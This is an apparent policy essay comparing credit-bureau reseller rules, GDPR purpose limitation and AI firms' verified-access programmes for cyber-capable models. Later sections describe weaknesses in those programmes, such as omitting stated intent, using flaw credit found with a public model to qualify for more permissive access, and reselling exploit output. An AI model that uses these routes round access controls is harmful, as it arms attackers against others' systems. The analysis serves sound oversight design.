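The U.S. Department of Justice's *Vietnamese National Sentenced to 13 Years in Prison* reports that more than 1,300 customers made over three million searches through Ngo's sites, and that he earned nearly $2 million. Criminals filed false tax returns worth $65 million in the names of 13,673 people whose details he had sold. Court Ventures wasn't responsible for all of that, because Ngo had been in business since 2007 and also stole data by hacking a company in New Jersey.

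Each company in the chain blamed another. Writing for Experian, Tschopp (2013) stressed in *Experian's Database Not Accessed by Scammer* that Ngo had gained access before Experian acquired Court Ventures, and that nobody had entered an Experian database. US Info Search replied that it had supplied data to Experian, and that Experian approved and monitored the customers. Experian sued the former owners of Court Ventures. In July 2015, days after Ngo was sentenced, consumers sued Experian for failing to detect him, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2015).

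All these accounts were partly true. Court Ventures had accepted an impostor as a customer, US Info Search had opened its files to customers it didn't choose, and Experian had taken over the account without finding the problem. Martin also complained that Experian had never given his company a record of Ngo's searches. Without that record, US Info Search couldn't work out whose details its database had supplied to him.

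### An intruder in a genuine customer's account

A fresh check might have exposed Ngo, because he wasn't who he claimed to be. It helps much less when a thief takes over an honest customer's account, because the customer's identity and purpose are both real.

In 2011 the FTC settled with three resellers, SettlementOne, ACRAnet and Fajilan and Associates, that combined the credit bureaus' reports for mortgage brokers and other clients. The FTC alleged that the resellers gave access to their online portals to clients that lacked basic protections such as firewalls and up-to-date antivirus software. Hackers broke into the clients' networks and obtained more than 1,800 credit reports.

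The FTC brought the cases partly under the purpose rule, because the resellers had supplied reports to hackers who had no permissible purpose. On this reading, a gatekeeper has to check both why a customer wants access and how well it protects its account. In *Statement of Commissioner Brill*, which three other commissioners supported, Brill (2011) accused the resellers of treating their duties as "a paper exercise". They had given their clients' security only a cursory look and hadn't trained the people using the reports. Even after discovering the break-ins, they didn't check whether other clients had the same weaknesses.

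The settlements required an independent security audit every other year for 20 years but included no fine. The commissioners explained that the FTC had never held resellers responsible for failures further down the chain, and they promised to call for fines in future.

US Info Search, whose files Ngo had searched, had a similar problem in 2023. A bot on Telegram was selling background reports on almost any American for between $8 and $40. The company at first suggested that thieves had taken the data from somewhere else, but then admitted to KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that the thieves had got into the account of a client it had vetted.

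The person behind the bot claimed to handle about 500 searches a day, most of them through an automated connection. That many extra searches would stand out on a small law firm's account, but they would be much harder to notice if the hijacked account belonged to a reseller, whose normal business is running searches for other people.

### Credit headers

US Info Search told customers that it specialised in "non-FCRA data", and the bureaus sell some of this data too, including credit headers. A credit header contains the identifying details attached to a credit file, such as the person's name, current and former addresses, phone number, date of birth and Social Security number. The bureaus collect these details for credit reports but also sell them separately to people who have no permissible purpose.

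They can do so because the Act's first test for a consumer report is whether the information bears on creditworthiness or similar traits. The FTC decided in its case against TransUnion in 2000 that age met this test, since lenders consider it, but that names, phone numbers and Social Security numbers did not. An address might bear on creditworthiness, but the FTC had no evidence that lenders used it that way. Courts have mostly agreed that identifying details fall outside the definition. The industry treats the whole header as exempt. The CFPB pointed out in 2024 that headers on sale still included dates of birth, despite the ruling on age.

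The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, closes part of this gap. If a bank gives a credit bureau someone's details, such as an address, under the law's credit reporting exception, the bureau may not pass them to marketers or anyone else without a permissible purpose. But the bureau may be free to sell the same details if it got them another way, and a buyer several companies later probably can't tell whether they are restricted.

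*The Secret Weapon Hackers Can Use to Dox Nearly Anyone in America*, an August 2023 investigation by the technology news site 404 Media, traced this data to criminals. The reporter gave a Telegram bot a person's name and the state they probably lived in. For $15 in Bitcoin, the bot returned every US address where the person had lived, their phone numbers and driving licence details, and the names and birth years of their relatives. It sometimes offered the Social Security number as well, for $20. The sellers advertised in chat groups used by criminals who rob and shoot people.

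The bureaus' data had reached these criminals through other companies, which supplied it to debt collectors, insurers and the police. Some of the criminals got access by stealing the identities of former police officers. 404 Media's *Feds Charge Alleged ‘TLO’ Underground Data Broker* reports that prosecutors later charged a Baltimore man with selling such data on more than 5,000 people. By 2024, dozens of people on the freelancing site Fiverr were offering searches in a TransUnion data tool, with Social Security numbers from $30, according to news reports cited by the CFPB.

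### The proposal to close the gap

The CFPB's December 2024 proposal, which also included the test of actual use described earlier, would have treated identifying details as a consumer report whenever a consumer reporting agency had collected them to prepare one. Buyers of these details, known as credit headers, would then have needed a permissible purpose, and resellers would have had to tell the credit bureau who the end user was.

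The CFPB argued that a name or address is a "personal characteristic", a term used in the Act's definition, and that nobody can use a credit report without first matching it to a person. It also cited section 608, which lets agencies give names, addresses and employers to government bodies that have no permissible purpose. If the Act had never covered those details, Congress wouldn't have needed to write that exception. This is the bureau's best legal argument, though decades of decisions go against it.

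Companies in the industry replied that banks use headers to confirm customers' identities under money-laundering laws, and that investigators use them to find missing children, disaster victims and witnesses. They said a purpose rule would add costs and cause delays when time was short. The CFPB thought they were exaggerating, because a lender checking an applicant's identity already has a permissible purpose, and anyone else could ask for written consent, get a court order or use sources outside the Act, such as property records. The bureau was also considering an exemption for government bodies.

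These answers work fairly well for fraud checks, where the person being checked is present and wants something. They are weaker for a private insurer looking for a crash witness, because the witness hasn't applied for anything and may not want to be found. The insurer would have to rely on a subpoena or public records. Even the finished rule wouldn't have stopped a thief with a stolen police identity from claiming a permissible purpose, but it would have reduced the number of companies holding accounts worth stealing.

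The CFPB withdrew the proposal on 15 May 2025, three days after withdrawing its guidance on permissible purposes. Its notice, also titled *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), said a rule was not "necessary or appropriate at this time". The proposal no longer matched the bureau's policy aims or its reading of the Act, and commenters had questioned whether the bureau had the power to make such a rule.

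The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the bureaus, had made that objection. In a press release, CDIA (2025) welcomed the withdrawal and repeated that the proposal did not fit the plain text of the FCRA. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, condemned the withdrawal. EPIC (2025) argued that the sale of personal data enables fraud and endangers public officials and survivors of domestic violence, and that the proposal would have made clear that many data brokers must obey the FCRA. The two sides were largely answering different questions, since the industry may be right that the 1970 statute doesn't cover a header even if EPIC is right that it should.

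### What governments have done since

According to *New law targets spam calls fueled by mortgage trigger leads* (Once, 2026), a federal law has limited who may buy trigger leads from the credit bureaus since 2026. A lender that buys a trigger lead learns that someone has just applied for a mortgage elsewhere, and applicants often get many calls from rival lenders as a result. The law does not restrict the general sale of headers.

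The Markup's *Following Markup investigation, Congress finds data brokers cost consumers tens of billions* (2026) reports that a congressional investigation estimated the cost of identity theft from data broker breaches at $20 billion. Major brokers promised to make opting out of their databases easier, but that still leaves the work to people who may never have heard of those companies.

Several states have gone further by banning sales of certain data. New Jersey's governor signed such a law, A5328, on 30 June 2026. It sets a penalty of $50,000 for each record sold, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). That is 20 times the FCRA's original maximum for a violation. Data brokers must also register with the state and pay up to $1.5 million a year. Other states that ban the sale of at least some sensitive data include Maryland, Oregon, Virginia and Connecticut (EPIC, 2026).

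New Jersey's definition of a sale would cover a deal like the one between Court Ventures and US Info Search. WilmerHale's *New Jersey Enacts Law Establishing Data Broker Registration Regime* (2026) notes that it includes sharing data for any "valuable consideration", and access to another company's files is surely valuable. But the law may do little about headers. Its ban covers sensitive data such as health, religion and financial account details, and a former address isn't obviously any of these. The law also exempts some information regulated under the FCRA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, as the law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes.

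These laws mostly restrict what kind of data companies may sell, whatever the buyer wants it for. Delaware's is closer to a purpose rule. MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that companies may sell sensitive data only if the sale is strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested.

### Who should be liable, and what must travel with the access

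If only the reseller is liable for misuse, the supplier has little reason to ask questions. Equifax allegedly kept supplying Direct Lending despite warning signs, and when the FTC acted, Equifax paid a third as much as Direct Lending did. A small reseller may also be unable to pay for the damage it causes. But if only the supplier is liable, the reseller has less reason to vet its customers, which only it can do.

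It is probably best to make the supplier answer to victims and regulators for the whole chain, and let it recover the money from whichever company failed. Under that rule, Ngo's victims would not have had to work out which of three companies had given him access. But suppliers might stop dealing with small resellers, whose customers might have nowhere else to go. AI companies have mostly avoided the question so far by banning the resale of restricted access.

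A company that buys another should also have to vet the customers it inherits. Section 607(a) requires a supplier to verify a "new prospective user", and Experian could easily have regarded a customer who had been paying for more than a year as neither new nor prospective.

A reseller would also need to pass on what its customer is authorised to do, as well as the customer's name. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example hires a security firm to test its network, and the firm uses an AI model through a reseller. The model's developer sees only the reseller's requests and can't tell an authorised test from an attack, because the reseller's customers test different networks every day. Each request would need to include the names of the firm and the hospital, the certified purpose, and a list of the systems the hospital has allowed the firm to attack. Section 607(e) requires the end user's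 name and purpose but nothing like the list of systems, which the developer would need in order to notice a request to attack another organisation's network.

Naming the end user in each request also lets the developer cut off a single dishonest customer. A developer that sees only the reseller's account has to cut off all of the reseller's customers or none, and it will hesitate to punish dozens of honest firms for the actions of one dishonest firm. The reseller should also have to give the supplier its records of use. Otherwise the supplier may be unable to tell what a thief has taken, as happened to US Info Search.

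Resellers should also tell each other when they refuse an applicant. A manager at US Info Search's parent company told KrebsOnSecurity that fraudsters he turns away apply again within a week using the same credentials. They could just as easily try a competitor. Kodex, a service that screens urgent police requests for customer data, offers a partial remedy by showing each client whether the same requester has approached other clients, as well as details such as the age of the requester's email address. If 20 resellers used a system like this, they would no longer be deciding independently, and an impostor's chance of getting past at least one of them should fall well below 64 per cent.

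None of this would help if the rule covered access to a model but not its output. An approved security firm could have the model write an exploit for an authorised test and then sell it to anyone, much as a bureau can sell a header without asking what the buyer wants it for. The firm's certification would have to cover the exploit as well as the access. That would be hard to enforce, because an exploit may contain no sign of which model wrote it or whose account requested it.

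## How precisely must a purpose be stated?

A security firm could certify that it will use an exploit "for security work" and then do almost anything without clearly breaking that promise. If it had to name one client and one week, a breach would be easy to recognise, but the firm would need a new certification for every job. Congress settled most such questions for credit reports by writing a closed list of permitted purposes into the FCRA. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets each organisation state its own purposes, so European regulators and courts have had to decide how precise the wording must be.

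### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, an organisation may collect personal data (information about an identifiable person) only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". It may not then process the data in a way incompatible with those purposes. Processing includes almost anything done with data, even storing it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022) that the organisation must decide on its purposes and state them clearly by the time it collects the data. The organisation must also be able to prove that it has complied.

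Besides stating a purpose, the organisation needs one of six legal grounds, which include the person's consent, the needs of a contract with that person, and a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not outweigh.

The rule bans only incompatible reuse, so a European company can argue that a new purpose is close enough to the old one, whereas a US credit bureau has to persuade Congress to add the new purpose to the list.

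### Which wordings are too vague?

The fullest official answer is *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) by the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection regulators. The opinion interprets the GDPR's predecessor, which used the same phrase. It says that a purpose must be detailed enough to show what kind of processing it includes and excludes. It adds that "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" would usually fail this test without more detail.

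The third of these matters most for restricted AI models. The opinion is about personal data, but a customer who certified that it wanted a model for "IT security" would make the same mistake. The phrase excludes almost nobody, because attackers and defenders both work on IT security.

A longer description does not always help. The Working Party warned that a long, legalistic one may consist mostly of disclaimers, and recommended a short notice with the details one click away. An organisation may group related activities under one overall purpose, but may not use that purpose to cover activities only remotely connected with it. If the notice is misleading or contradicts what the organisation does, regulators should work out the real purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect, so in theory a company gains nothing by writing a purpose that covers everything.

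Regulators have sometimes rejected vague purposes. In 2014 the Dutch authority ordered Google to stop relying on "the provision of the Google service" as a purpose. Biega and Finck (2021) describe the case in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*. But they also found Netflix telling its users that it processed their data to "enhance customer experience", which is close to wording that regulators had rejected years before.

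Biega and Finck doubt that stricter wording would achieve much. A video service that cannot give its purpose as "improving user experience" can write "provide personalized video recommendations" instead, which would very likely be accepted, and then do what it had planned. In a Belgian case from 2021, a school emailed parents without hiding their addresses from one another, and the regulator found that the school didn't need to share the addresses to inform the parents. Biega and Finck wonder whether the school would have won if it had also listed "networking between parents" as a purpose. They conclude that stating a purpose is largely an exercise in "skilled legal drafting", and that the ban on incompatible reuse constrains organisations much more.

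This criticism is strongest where the organisation writes its own purpose and nobody has to approve it. An AI company that vets its customers can reject a purpose because it is too broad or because the company objects to the purpose itself. Even so, Biega and Finck rather undervalue how precise wording makes departures from a stated purpose easier to see. Once the video service has said it will use viewing histories for recommendations, selling them to an insurer is clearly a different purpose.

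### When data may serve a new purpose

Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one:

- any link between the two purposes
- the context in which the organisation collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, such as whether it reveals someone's health or criminal record
- the possible consequences for those people
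- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The list is not exhaustive, and the article assigns no weights to the factors. An organisation can skip the test if the person consents to the new purpose or if a suitable law authorises it.

The Working Party illustrated the range of cases with a shop that delivers boxes of organic vegetables. The shop can obviously use a customer's address every week to deliver the box. It needs to think harder before using the customer's purchase history to advertise its dairy products, or before passing that history to a business contact who has opened a butchery nearby. Secretly giving smaller discounts to customers with Apple computers would almost certainly be incompatible with the original purpose.

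Suppose a shop keeps its online chats with customers about their orders. It told customers it would use the chats to answer questions and handle complaints, and it now wants to train an AI model on them.

The link between training a model on a shop's chats and the original purpose of collecting them depends on the model. Training a chatbot to answer the same kinds of questions for the same shop is close to that purpose. If the shop sold the chats to a developer of general-purpose models, there would hardly be a link, since people might use the finished model to write poetry or screen job applicants.

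The context supports the same conclusion. Someone who messages a shop about a lost parcel expects an employee to read the message and the shop to keep it in case of a dispute. They might not be surprised that the shop also learns from it, but they would probably be surprised that another company had it.

Most of the chats will be routine, but a customer returning an incontinence product or asking how to read a pregnancy test has revealed something about their health. The GDPR gives such data special protection, and the shop would need a separate justification for using it. The shop can't safely assume that a large archive contains no such messages.

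The worst likely consequence is that the model memorises a customer's address and repeats it to a stranger. This would be hard to fix because, as Biega and Finck point out, nobody has a practical way to remove personal data from a trained model without considerable cost.

Safeguards can make up for some of these weaknesses. The shop could strip out names, addresses and order numbers, drop every chat about a health product, warn customers and let them object, and test whether the chatbot repeats anything personal before releasing it. Competent regulators could disagree about the outcomes, but the shop's own chatbot would probably pass with these safeguards and fail without them. Selling the chats would probably fail either way, unless the shop made them truly anonymous, in which case the GDPR would no longer apply.

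### Digi and the forgotten copy

The Court of Justice applied the factors to a much simpler case of reuse. In April 2018 Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server failure. It copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database while it dealt with the problem, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker", who looks for security flaws to report them, got into Digi's data on about 322,000 people and told the company. Digi fixed the flaw, offered the hacker a reward and reported the breach.

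The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000) for breaking both purpose limitation and storage limitation, which lets an organisation keep identifiable data only as long as its purposes require. Digi argued that the test database had the same purpose as the original, to serve its subscribers. The regulator said that testing and fixing errors was a different purpose.

The Court of Justice left the final decision to the Hungarian court but strongly suggested that making the copy was acceptable in principle. Errors in a subscriber database can disrupt the service that subscribers pay for, so fixing them has a specific link with the contract, and customers would expect it. However, Digi should not have kept the copy after the tests, even though it had only forgotten to delete it.

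Halász reports in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that the Budapest court then annulled the finding on purpose limitation and upheld the one on storage. In June 2023 the regulator reduced the fine by a fifth, to 80 million forints. The court also remarked that satisfying even one of the factors in Article 6(4) may be enough. This reading is far more lenient than the Working Party's approach, which weighs the factors together. If other courts adopted this reading, the shop could perhaps sell its customers' chats as long as it encrypted them first.

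In this case, it was much easier to tell when the purpose had ended than exactly what it covered. Lawyers could dispute whether fixing errors was part of a subscription contract, but Digi clearly no longer needed the test database a year after the tests.

### Meta and the limits of a broad purpose

Meta linked people's Facebook accounts with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, treated the terms allowing this as an abuse of Meta's dominant position. The Court of Justice ruled on the dispute in July 2023, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) reproduces the ruling.

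The case concerned legal grounds for processing, not compatible reuse, but it limits how much a company can justify by describing its service broadly. If Meta relies on its contract with users, the processing must be "objectively indispensable" to something the contract is meant to provide, so that the contract's main subject could not be achieved without it. If Meta relies on a legitimate interest, it must tell users what the interest is, process only what is strictly necessary for it, and show that users' rights do not outweigh it.

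Meta had also cited product improvement to justify its processing. Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt* notes that the Court doubted whether this could override users' rights, given the scale of the processing and the fact that users would not reasonably expect it. The German court had to make the final decision, but a company that collects chats "to provide and improve our service" should expect to defend "provide" and "improve" separately, and "improve" will be harder to defend.

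A year later the Court considered a purpose that everyone understood. In 2018 Meta had introduced new terms that people had to accept to use Facebook. The privacy activist Max Schrems accepted them and then regularly received advertisements and event invitations aimed at gay men, according to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024). He had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion.

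In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Meta could not use all the data it held for targeted advertising without restricting that data by age or type. Schrems's public remark about his sexual orientation did not entitle Meta to gather other data about it, for instance from outside websites, and use that data for advertising. The Court relied on the rule of data minimisation, which allows an organisation to use only the data that its purpose requires.

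The Court went further on retention, saying that storing users' data for an unlimited period for targeted advertising is a "disproportionate interference" with their rights, as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Game changer* (2024). The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that Meta also had to limit how long it collected the data to what was strictly necessary. The ruling didn't give a number of months, so companies can still argue over how long is acceptable.

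In these cases, the Court asked whether the company needed the data, how much it used and how long it kept the data. It never rejected a purpose because the wording was too broad, which is harder to judge from records. A purpose rule for AI could take this approach by attaching limits on time and quantity to each listed purpose, so that a regulator wouldn't have to decide every case by interpreting a phrase.

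### Training a model before anyone knows its uses

Digi and Meta knew what they wanted the data for, but the developer of a general-purpose model knows at most a few of the uses its customers will find for it. "Training an AI model" describes what the developer will do with the data but gives little indication of why.

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, says in its guidance on AI that a developer that cannot list a model's future uses should state what type of model it is building and what functions the model could feasibly perform, such as translating, summarising or answering questions. This tells people more than "developing generative AI" would. But a purpose written this way describes the model's capabilities, not what people will use them for, and they may want a translation for good or bad reasons.

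The GDPR also has exceptions that might cover training. It treats further processing for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation adopts suitable safeguards. Biega and Finck ask whether machine learning could count as statistics. The GDPR's preamble says statistical results must be aggregate data, and nobody may use them to support decisions about a particular person. A search company that trains a ranking model on everyone's clicks might therefore qualify, but it would lose the exception once it used one person's history to rearrange that person's results.

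On that reasoning, a developer might train a chatbot as a statistical exercise and lose the exception when a customer used it to assess a job applicant. The developer would have to know what its customers were doing, which the exception had seemed to make unnecessary. The research exception covers privately funded work, but Biega and Finck observe that at companies like Google the same people often do research and build products.

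In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, issued its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The Board said that developers could sometimes train on personal data without consent if they had a legitimate interest, such as building a chatbot to assist users. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The developer must also show that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. That balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, including how others might later use the model.

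The Board also said that training a model unlawfully can make its later use unlawful, and that a company deploying someone else's model should check how the developer trained it. But if the model is anonymous, meaning that nobody could realistically extract personal data from it, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation. In the regulators' main statement on AI training, the Board expressly left out the compatibility test of Article 6(4), so it did not address whether the shop may reuse its customers' chats.

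In spring 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in the EU unless they objected. A consumer organisation asked a German court, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, to stop it. The court refused on 23 May 2025, finding in a preliminary assessment that Meta had a legitimate interest and that users could protect themselves by objecting or making their posts private. In August a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar request because it did not consider the matter urgent enough for an emergency order.

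The Cologne decision is a little hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's doubts about product improvement. But the posts were already public, and Meta had announced its plan and let people opt out. The shop's customers wrote in private chats, so the shop would have a weaker case than Meta's.

The European Commission has proposed making such reuse easier. Its "digital omnibus" of November 2025, a package of changes to several EU laws, would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. It would also treat further processing for research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose, without requiring an assessment of the factors in Article 6(4), and would define research so that it can also serve a commercial interest. A developer might then argue that training a new model is research, and so avoid comparing its purpose with the one for which the data was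 collected. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, both had to agree before the changes could become law.

### Should purpose limitation survive?

Some scholars and politicians had given up on purpose limitation before chatbots became popular, and Biega and Finck quote several of them. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova wrote in 2016 that big data can reach its potential only if companies repeatedly reuse data for different purposes. In the same year Moerel and Prins concluded that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned". If that argument was fair for databases, it is stronger for general-purpose models, whose main attraction is that one round of training serves thousands of uses.

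Biega and Finck want to revive the principle. Much of their evidence shows that companies could manage with less data. In search, recommendation and image recognition, adding data brings diminishing improvements, and some systems still perform well after researchers shuffle data between users' profiles. This is a good answer to companies that claim to need all the data, but it does less to answer the critics' other point, because a developer that trains on half as much data still doesn't know what people will do with the model.

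Biega and Finck more usefully suggest tying a purpose to something measurable. A search company could say which function it wants to improve and how it will measure progress, such as by how often people have to rephrase a query. If the figure didn't improve, the company would have trouble claiming that it needed the data. Biega and Finck admit that this is difficult, since measures often give conflicting results and a company could choose a convenient one. They also blame weak enforcement, because outsiders have almost no way to check whether a privacy notice matches what a company does.

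In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that regulating training data misses much of the danger, and they propose extending the principle to the models themselves. Suppose that researchers train a model to recognise depression, using recordings of patients who agreed to this. The finished model may contain no personal data, so the GDPR may not stop the researchers from passing it to an employer that wants to screen the voices of job applicants who never gave the researchers any data. Under the proposal, the developer would have to fix a purpose when it trained the model, and that purpose would bind later users too.

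This comes closest to licensing an AI system by purpose, and it works well for a model that does one thing. It is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single original purpose to pass on. A developer would either write a purpose so broad that it restricted nobody or give up most of what makes the model valuable. For such models, it makes more sense to attach the purpose to each customer's access than to the model's training.

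Technical controls do not yet solve the problem. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to alter data before its owner releases it so that only one chosen model can interpret it. In a test on images, the chosen model's accuracy fell only from 80.3 to 80.2 per cent, while the other models' accuracy fell to about 0.1 per cent. However, whoever runs the chosen model can still use the results for any purpose.

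### How narrow is narrow enough?

A purpose is narrow enough if someone other than the user could compare it with a record of use and find a contradiction. The table applies this test to four ways the hospital from the earlier example might certify its security work.

| Certified purpose | Use that would break it | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Hardly any technical request | The user's motives |
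| Authorised penetration testing | An attack that the owner had not approved | Proof of the owner's approval |
| Testing the hospital's own systems | An attack on the clinic across town | A way to tell whose network it is |
| Testing 40 listed addresses from 1 to 14 March | An attack on any other address, or on 15 March | The log of requests |

Only the last version lets a checker find a breach from the log alone, if the log shows the real target. The number of flats on the ChoicePoint landlord's application was useful in a similar way, because someone could compare it with the number of reports. Even with this version, a checker would not catch a tester who copied patients' records from one of the 40 listed addresses for personal use.

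The narrow version can also cause delays and create a security risk. If the hospital finds on 10 March that a forgotten server has a 41st address, its testers have to stop and apply again, while an intruder could carry on. If it runs one test a month and every certification takes two weeks, which is Anthropic's target for a first application, it could spend 24 weeks of the year waiting. It also has to give the AI company a list of its systems, which would be useful to anyone who stole it. After a few delays, the hospital would probably list every address it owns for the whole year, which would remove much of the precision.

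The European compatibility test might help the hospital, which could argue that the 41st address is closely linked to the other 40, but someone has to judge that argument. Digi reported its breach in September 2019, and the regulator did not set the final fine until June 2023. A model has to answer or refuse within seconds. An AI company could therefore use narrow limits to decide which requests to let through automatically, and leave compatibility questions to a person who can approve an extension the same day or review the request afterwards.

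## How do AI companies already grant access by purpose?

Anthropic and OpenAI both run verified-access programmes, which relax a model's safeguards for users whose identity and work the company has checked. The programmes cover computer security and biology. Neither company makes its security customers certify anything as precise as 40 addresses and two weeks in March. Applicants have to describe their work, but most of the evidence they supply shows who they are and how well they protect their accounts.

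### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started by inviting organisations it had chosen. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave them a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

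The partners' stated purpose was to defend their own systems and widely used open-source software, but Anthropic chose them based on who they were. Open-source maintainers could apply for access, while a small bank with the same purpose as JPMorganChase had to wait.

Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On 6 October it opened models of this class to applicants through an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, and moved the Glasswing members into the programme's top tier without requiring them to reapply. In six months, Anthropic had gone from choosing its users to publishing conditions that any organisation could try to meet.

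### Anthropic's three tiers

Before October, the Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access. It now has three.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Running security operations, responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations only | 75 |
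| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | 25 |

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, since most of its security staff only need to defend the grid. An applicant must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it needs to do that Red Team Access would not allow. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no target for how long that takes. The requirement to show need resembles the European rule of data minimisation, because a good purpose does not justify more access than it requires.

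Defense Access requires much less evidence. An individual needs a passport or similar photo identification and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation supplies the same registration details as the hospital did. Both describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A passport reveals almost nothing about what somebody will do with the model, so at this level Anthropic largely takes the applicant's word about purpose.

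The hospital in the earlier example applied for Red Team Access as an in-house team. A penetration-testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as accreditation from the testing body CREST or full membership of FIRST, an international association of security incident response teams. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its testing services and employ at least two certified testers. It must also supply a client reference, a redacted report or a similar document from the past 12 months.

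Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry or with the issuer, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's. These checks would probably have stopped several of the ChoicePoint thieves, whose paperwork came from suspended companies or was out of date.

One of the accepted credentials, recent public credit for discovering a software flaw, looks rather weak. SecurityWeek reports that users could search source code for flaws with Claude Opus 5, a generally available model, without any verification. An impostor could therefore use that model to find a flaw in an open-source project, report it, and offer the credit as evidence for access to a more permissive model. Anthropic warns that the right evidence does not guarantee approval, so a reviewer might still notice that the firm had no other history.

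### Limits on people and passwords

The caps on users limit how many people could misuse the access or have their accounts stolen. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the cap. If a firm with Red Team Access had 70 testers and six administrators, it would exceed the cap of 75 by one, and everyone would lose access until it removed somebody. In the two higher tiers, a firm may add only members of the team named in its application. A sudden request to add 40 strangers would stand out, as ChoicePoint's landlord should have for ordering too many reports.

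Applicants must also attest to security measures unrelated to their purpose. Besides background checks and phishing-resistant logins, Red Team Access requires company-controlled devices and restrictions on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

Even for Defense Access, organisations must replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a password that lets software send requests to the model. The person behind the Telegram bot claimed to use US Info Search's data about 500 times a day. At that rate, someone who stole a new key could make up to 3,500 requests before it expired. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys, and Anthropic recommends a system that issues temporary credentials instead.

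Anthropic goes further than the FTC did in 2011, when the FTC blamed three resellers for their clients' poor security. Anthropic requires good security before granting access, although it relies on the applicant's own statement for most of the security measures.

### What no tier permits

Every tier excludes the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Fintable (2026) reproduces an email in which Anthropic told an applicant that it would also keep blocking ransomware development, whatever the applicant's status in the programme.

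Unlike extortion, which is a purpose, a denial-of-service attack is a technique. It floods a website or network with traffic until it stops working, and a hospital might reasonably want to test its own booking system this way. As Anthropic's rule is worded, the hospital can't use the model for this even with its chief executive's written authorisation. The ban therefore works like a capability rule within a programme that otherwise grants access by purpose. It prevents some legitimate testing, but nobody has to work out whether a particular attack was authorised.

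The ban on stated malicious intent covers much less, since an attacker can simply leave the intent out.

### Work for customers

An approved organisation may normally use its access only on its own code, products and infrastructure. Anthropic also counts bug bounty work as internal use. In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays those who report them. The researcher must follow the bounty's rules and not be working for a client.

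Serving customers without separate approval for each service or product can get a firm removed from the programme. Anthropic treats three arrangements differently, depending on how close the customer gets to the model:

| Arrangement | What the customer can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Anthropic accepts applications |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Anthropic accepts applications, for Defense Access only |
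| Unconstrained product | Use any other product, including one that lets the customer prompt the model | Not yet available |

Anthropic has been opening access in stages. An earlier version of the rules, also from October, did not let firms apply to offer constrained products. For now, Anthropic requires the makers of these products to let it retain data.

In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic says direct access is the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards something harmful. If a tool returns only a suggested patch or a security alert, its user cannot request an exploit instead.

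A constrained product avoids much of the difficulty of judging purpose because it does only one job, so customers don't have to convince anyone that they mean well. This is probably the most promising idea in any of the programmes, but the provider still needs to know whose software the customer is scanning, because a list of flaws that helps a company fix its own code could also help an outsider attack it. Attackers can also sometimes work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs.

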